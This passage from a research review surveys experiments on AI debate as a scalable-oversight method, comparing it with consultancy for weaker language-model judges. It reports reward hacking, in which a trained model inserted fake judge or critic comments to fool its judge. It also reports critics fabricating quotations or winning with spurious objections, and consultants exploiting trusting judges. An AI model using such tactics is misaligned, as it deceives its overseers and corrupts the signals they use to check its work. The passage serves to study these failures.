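Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 for sceptics. Nearly all of that difference arose because the single adviser in consultancy affected the two groups differently.

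In the published subgroups, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. With debate they were right 70% of the time, so it was much safer than advice of unknown honesty but clearly worse than honest advice. In the student debates by Michael and colleagues, debate had come close to honest advice.

Language-model judges can be even more trusting. The judge in the study by Khan and colleagues sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, and a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, called it "way too exploitable by consultancy". Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, corrected for this by training their judge on people's verdicts until it no longer leaned towards the consultant. They used hidden stories again and compared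 debate with three kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge evaluates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| Two consultants separately, one for each answer, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants in one transcript, neither replying to the other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate still beat a single consultant by nine points, but seven of those points came from letting the judge read both sides together, which is close to the control missing from the student debates. Hearing the debaters answer each other added at most two points.

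Unlike the judges given protocol training in the image experiments, this judge learned from earlier transcripts by people and GPT-4, not from the consultants it would face. The results support the link between exploitability and debate's lead, but they do not show whether the lead would disappear if the judge were trained against its own consultants.

### When the judge can use a critic

The best evidence on what a judge needs comes from tasks where the judge can see the whole problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark and argue for its solution. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

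The next table shows gains in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the solution itself.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
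|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

Debate helped when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and when the judge checked what the critic said. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it.

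Elasky and colleagues describe this elsewhere as a threshold of judge ability, but the evidence doesn't isolate one. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so either could be the cause. The judge's ability to solve the problem alone doesn't predict the gain well either. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and gained a lot, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. The size of the gain also depends on the instructions. With a simpler prompt for the judge, debate's lead in the first pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because consultancy did better.

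The team later added mathematics, where the choice of baseline matters even more:

| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but did no better than showing the judge the solution without any argument. The consultant had made the judge perform worse, and the critic roughly reversed that effect. Only the strongest pairing did better with debate than with the solution alone. On code and logic, the three gains in the earlier table also remain when debate is compared with showing the solution alone.

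In the pairings that benefited, removing every rebuttal left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged, so nearly all of the benefit came from one independent criticism. The results therefore don't show that judges can follow a long exchange. Judges also did much worse when the critic was wrong, and the team suspects that judges often just accept the critic's opinion. But critics are probably wrong more often on hard problems, which would lower the judges' scores anyway.

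In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where both debaters had to defend assigned answers, debate's effect on the accuracy of language-model judges varied widely. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and accuracy for the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma started with more correct answers than the human judges, but they improved, while Gemma ended up close to guessing. This suggests that a judge's knowledge of the subject matters less than how it evaluates arguments.

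### What training to win does

Arnesen and colleagues reported the first positive result for trained debaters. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to win debates against itself, using the judge's confidence as its reward. Judge accuracy rose by four points, although the training never used the right answers. Training a consultant the same way did not improve it.

After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. A second, untrained judge ranked successive versions of the debater almost exactly as the first judge did, but the two judges agreed much less about the consultants. The agents trained by Perez and colleagues had also persuaded readers they had not trained on, but in this experiment only the debater, which had an opponent, learned arguments that worked well on a new judge.

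In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a larger model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on mathematics problems with a weaker, frozen judge. One condition rewarded the model for convincing the judge that its solution was correct. In the other, the model also played a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It added fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions, and by 60% of the way through training it was doing this almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as at the start, and the model's accuracy held up. On problems held out from training, the share of correct final answers peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained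 on the true answers.

The two-point gain is small, but avoiding a collapse in accuracy matters more in practice, because an overseer without the right answers couldn't tell when to stop training. The result still falls short of the hope that better debaters produce better verdicts, since debate kept this judge from getting worse without making it much better. Even that required a limit on the length of the critic's arguments. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every time.

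A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which the DeepMind team discusses, had less reassuring results. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. Stronger opponents had caused a similar split in the image experiments. Training can evidently improve a system's answers while making the debates about them worse.

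It is still unclear how strong the opponent must be. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and criticisms for 28 problems and selecting the most successful. On programming problems, selecting solutions the judge favored raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy. Also selecting the critic's strongest criticisms made no measurable difference. But the DeepMind team found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic was no better than none. A solver in full training may have time to learn which errors a frozen critic misses, and picking the best of ten or twenty solutions would not reveal this effect. With only 28 problems, Arcadia's test could also have missed a modest benefit from stronger criticisms.

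A judge's written reasoning from debates can also help train other models. Adhikari and Lapata used it to train LLaVA-1.5, which had not taken part in the debates. The model's average accuracy on question types left out of its training rose from 45.3% to 52.1%. Training on reasoning from consultancies instead lowered accuracy to 43.4%, so the gain did not come simply from copying a larger model's style.

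### Where the comparison breaks down

Language models can invent evidence, unlike the debaters in the pixel game. When the DeepMind team weakened its judge by removing its reasoning steps, the critic began fabricating quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Experiments that hide a story from the judge partly avoid this problem by marking genuine quotations, but a mathematical argument has no equivalent mark.

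Language models also bring habits from earlier training. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 145 moral and other contested questions, then had them argue both sides. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views, even as consultants with no opponent. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But these models had been trained to be honest, and the questions had no agreed answers. True answers may therefore win some language-model debates because the models are practised at defending what they believe, an advantage the search programs in the pixel game lacked.

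Reward can change such habits quickly. The DeepMind team told its solver to give wrong answers, and at first it did, sometimes writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Training on the judge's verdicts soon overrode the instruction, because correct solutions won more often. If wrong answers had won more often, the same training could have led an honest solver to give them.

Several of the most favourable results come from experiments in which no model deliberately lied. Adhikari and Lapata's models defended only their own answers, and the critics in the tests by Elasky and colleagues were free to agree. These experiments show that a second model can expose an honest mistake, but an overseer also has to worry about a system that deliberately gives a false answer.

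Like Kenton and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues doubt that hiding a text from the judge can stand in for a gap in reasoning ability. The mathematics experiment comes closer to the real problem, but the gap in ability was small. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself, eight percentage points fewer than the best solver trained with debate. Both models also came from the same family, so they may miss the same errors. An overseer facing a far more capable system would often be unable to solve the problem, and the system could use obfuscated arguments.
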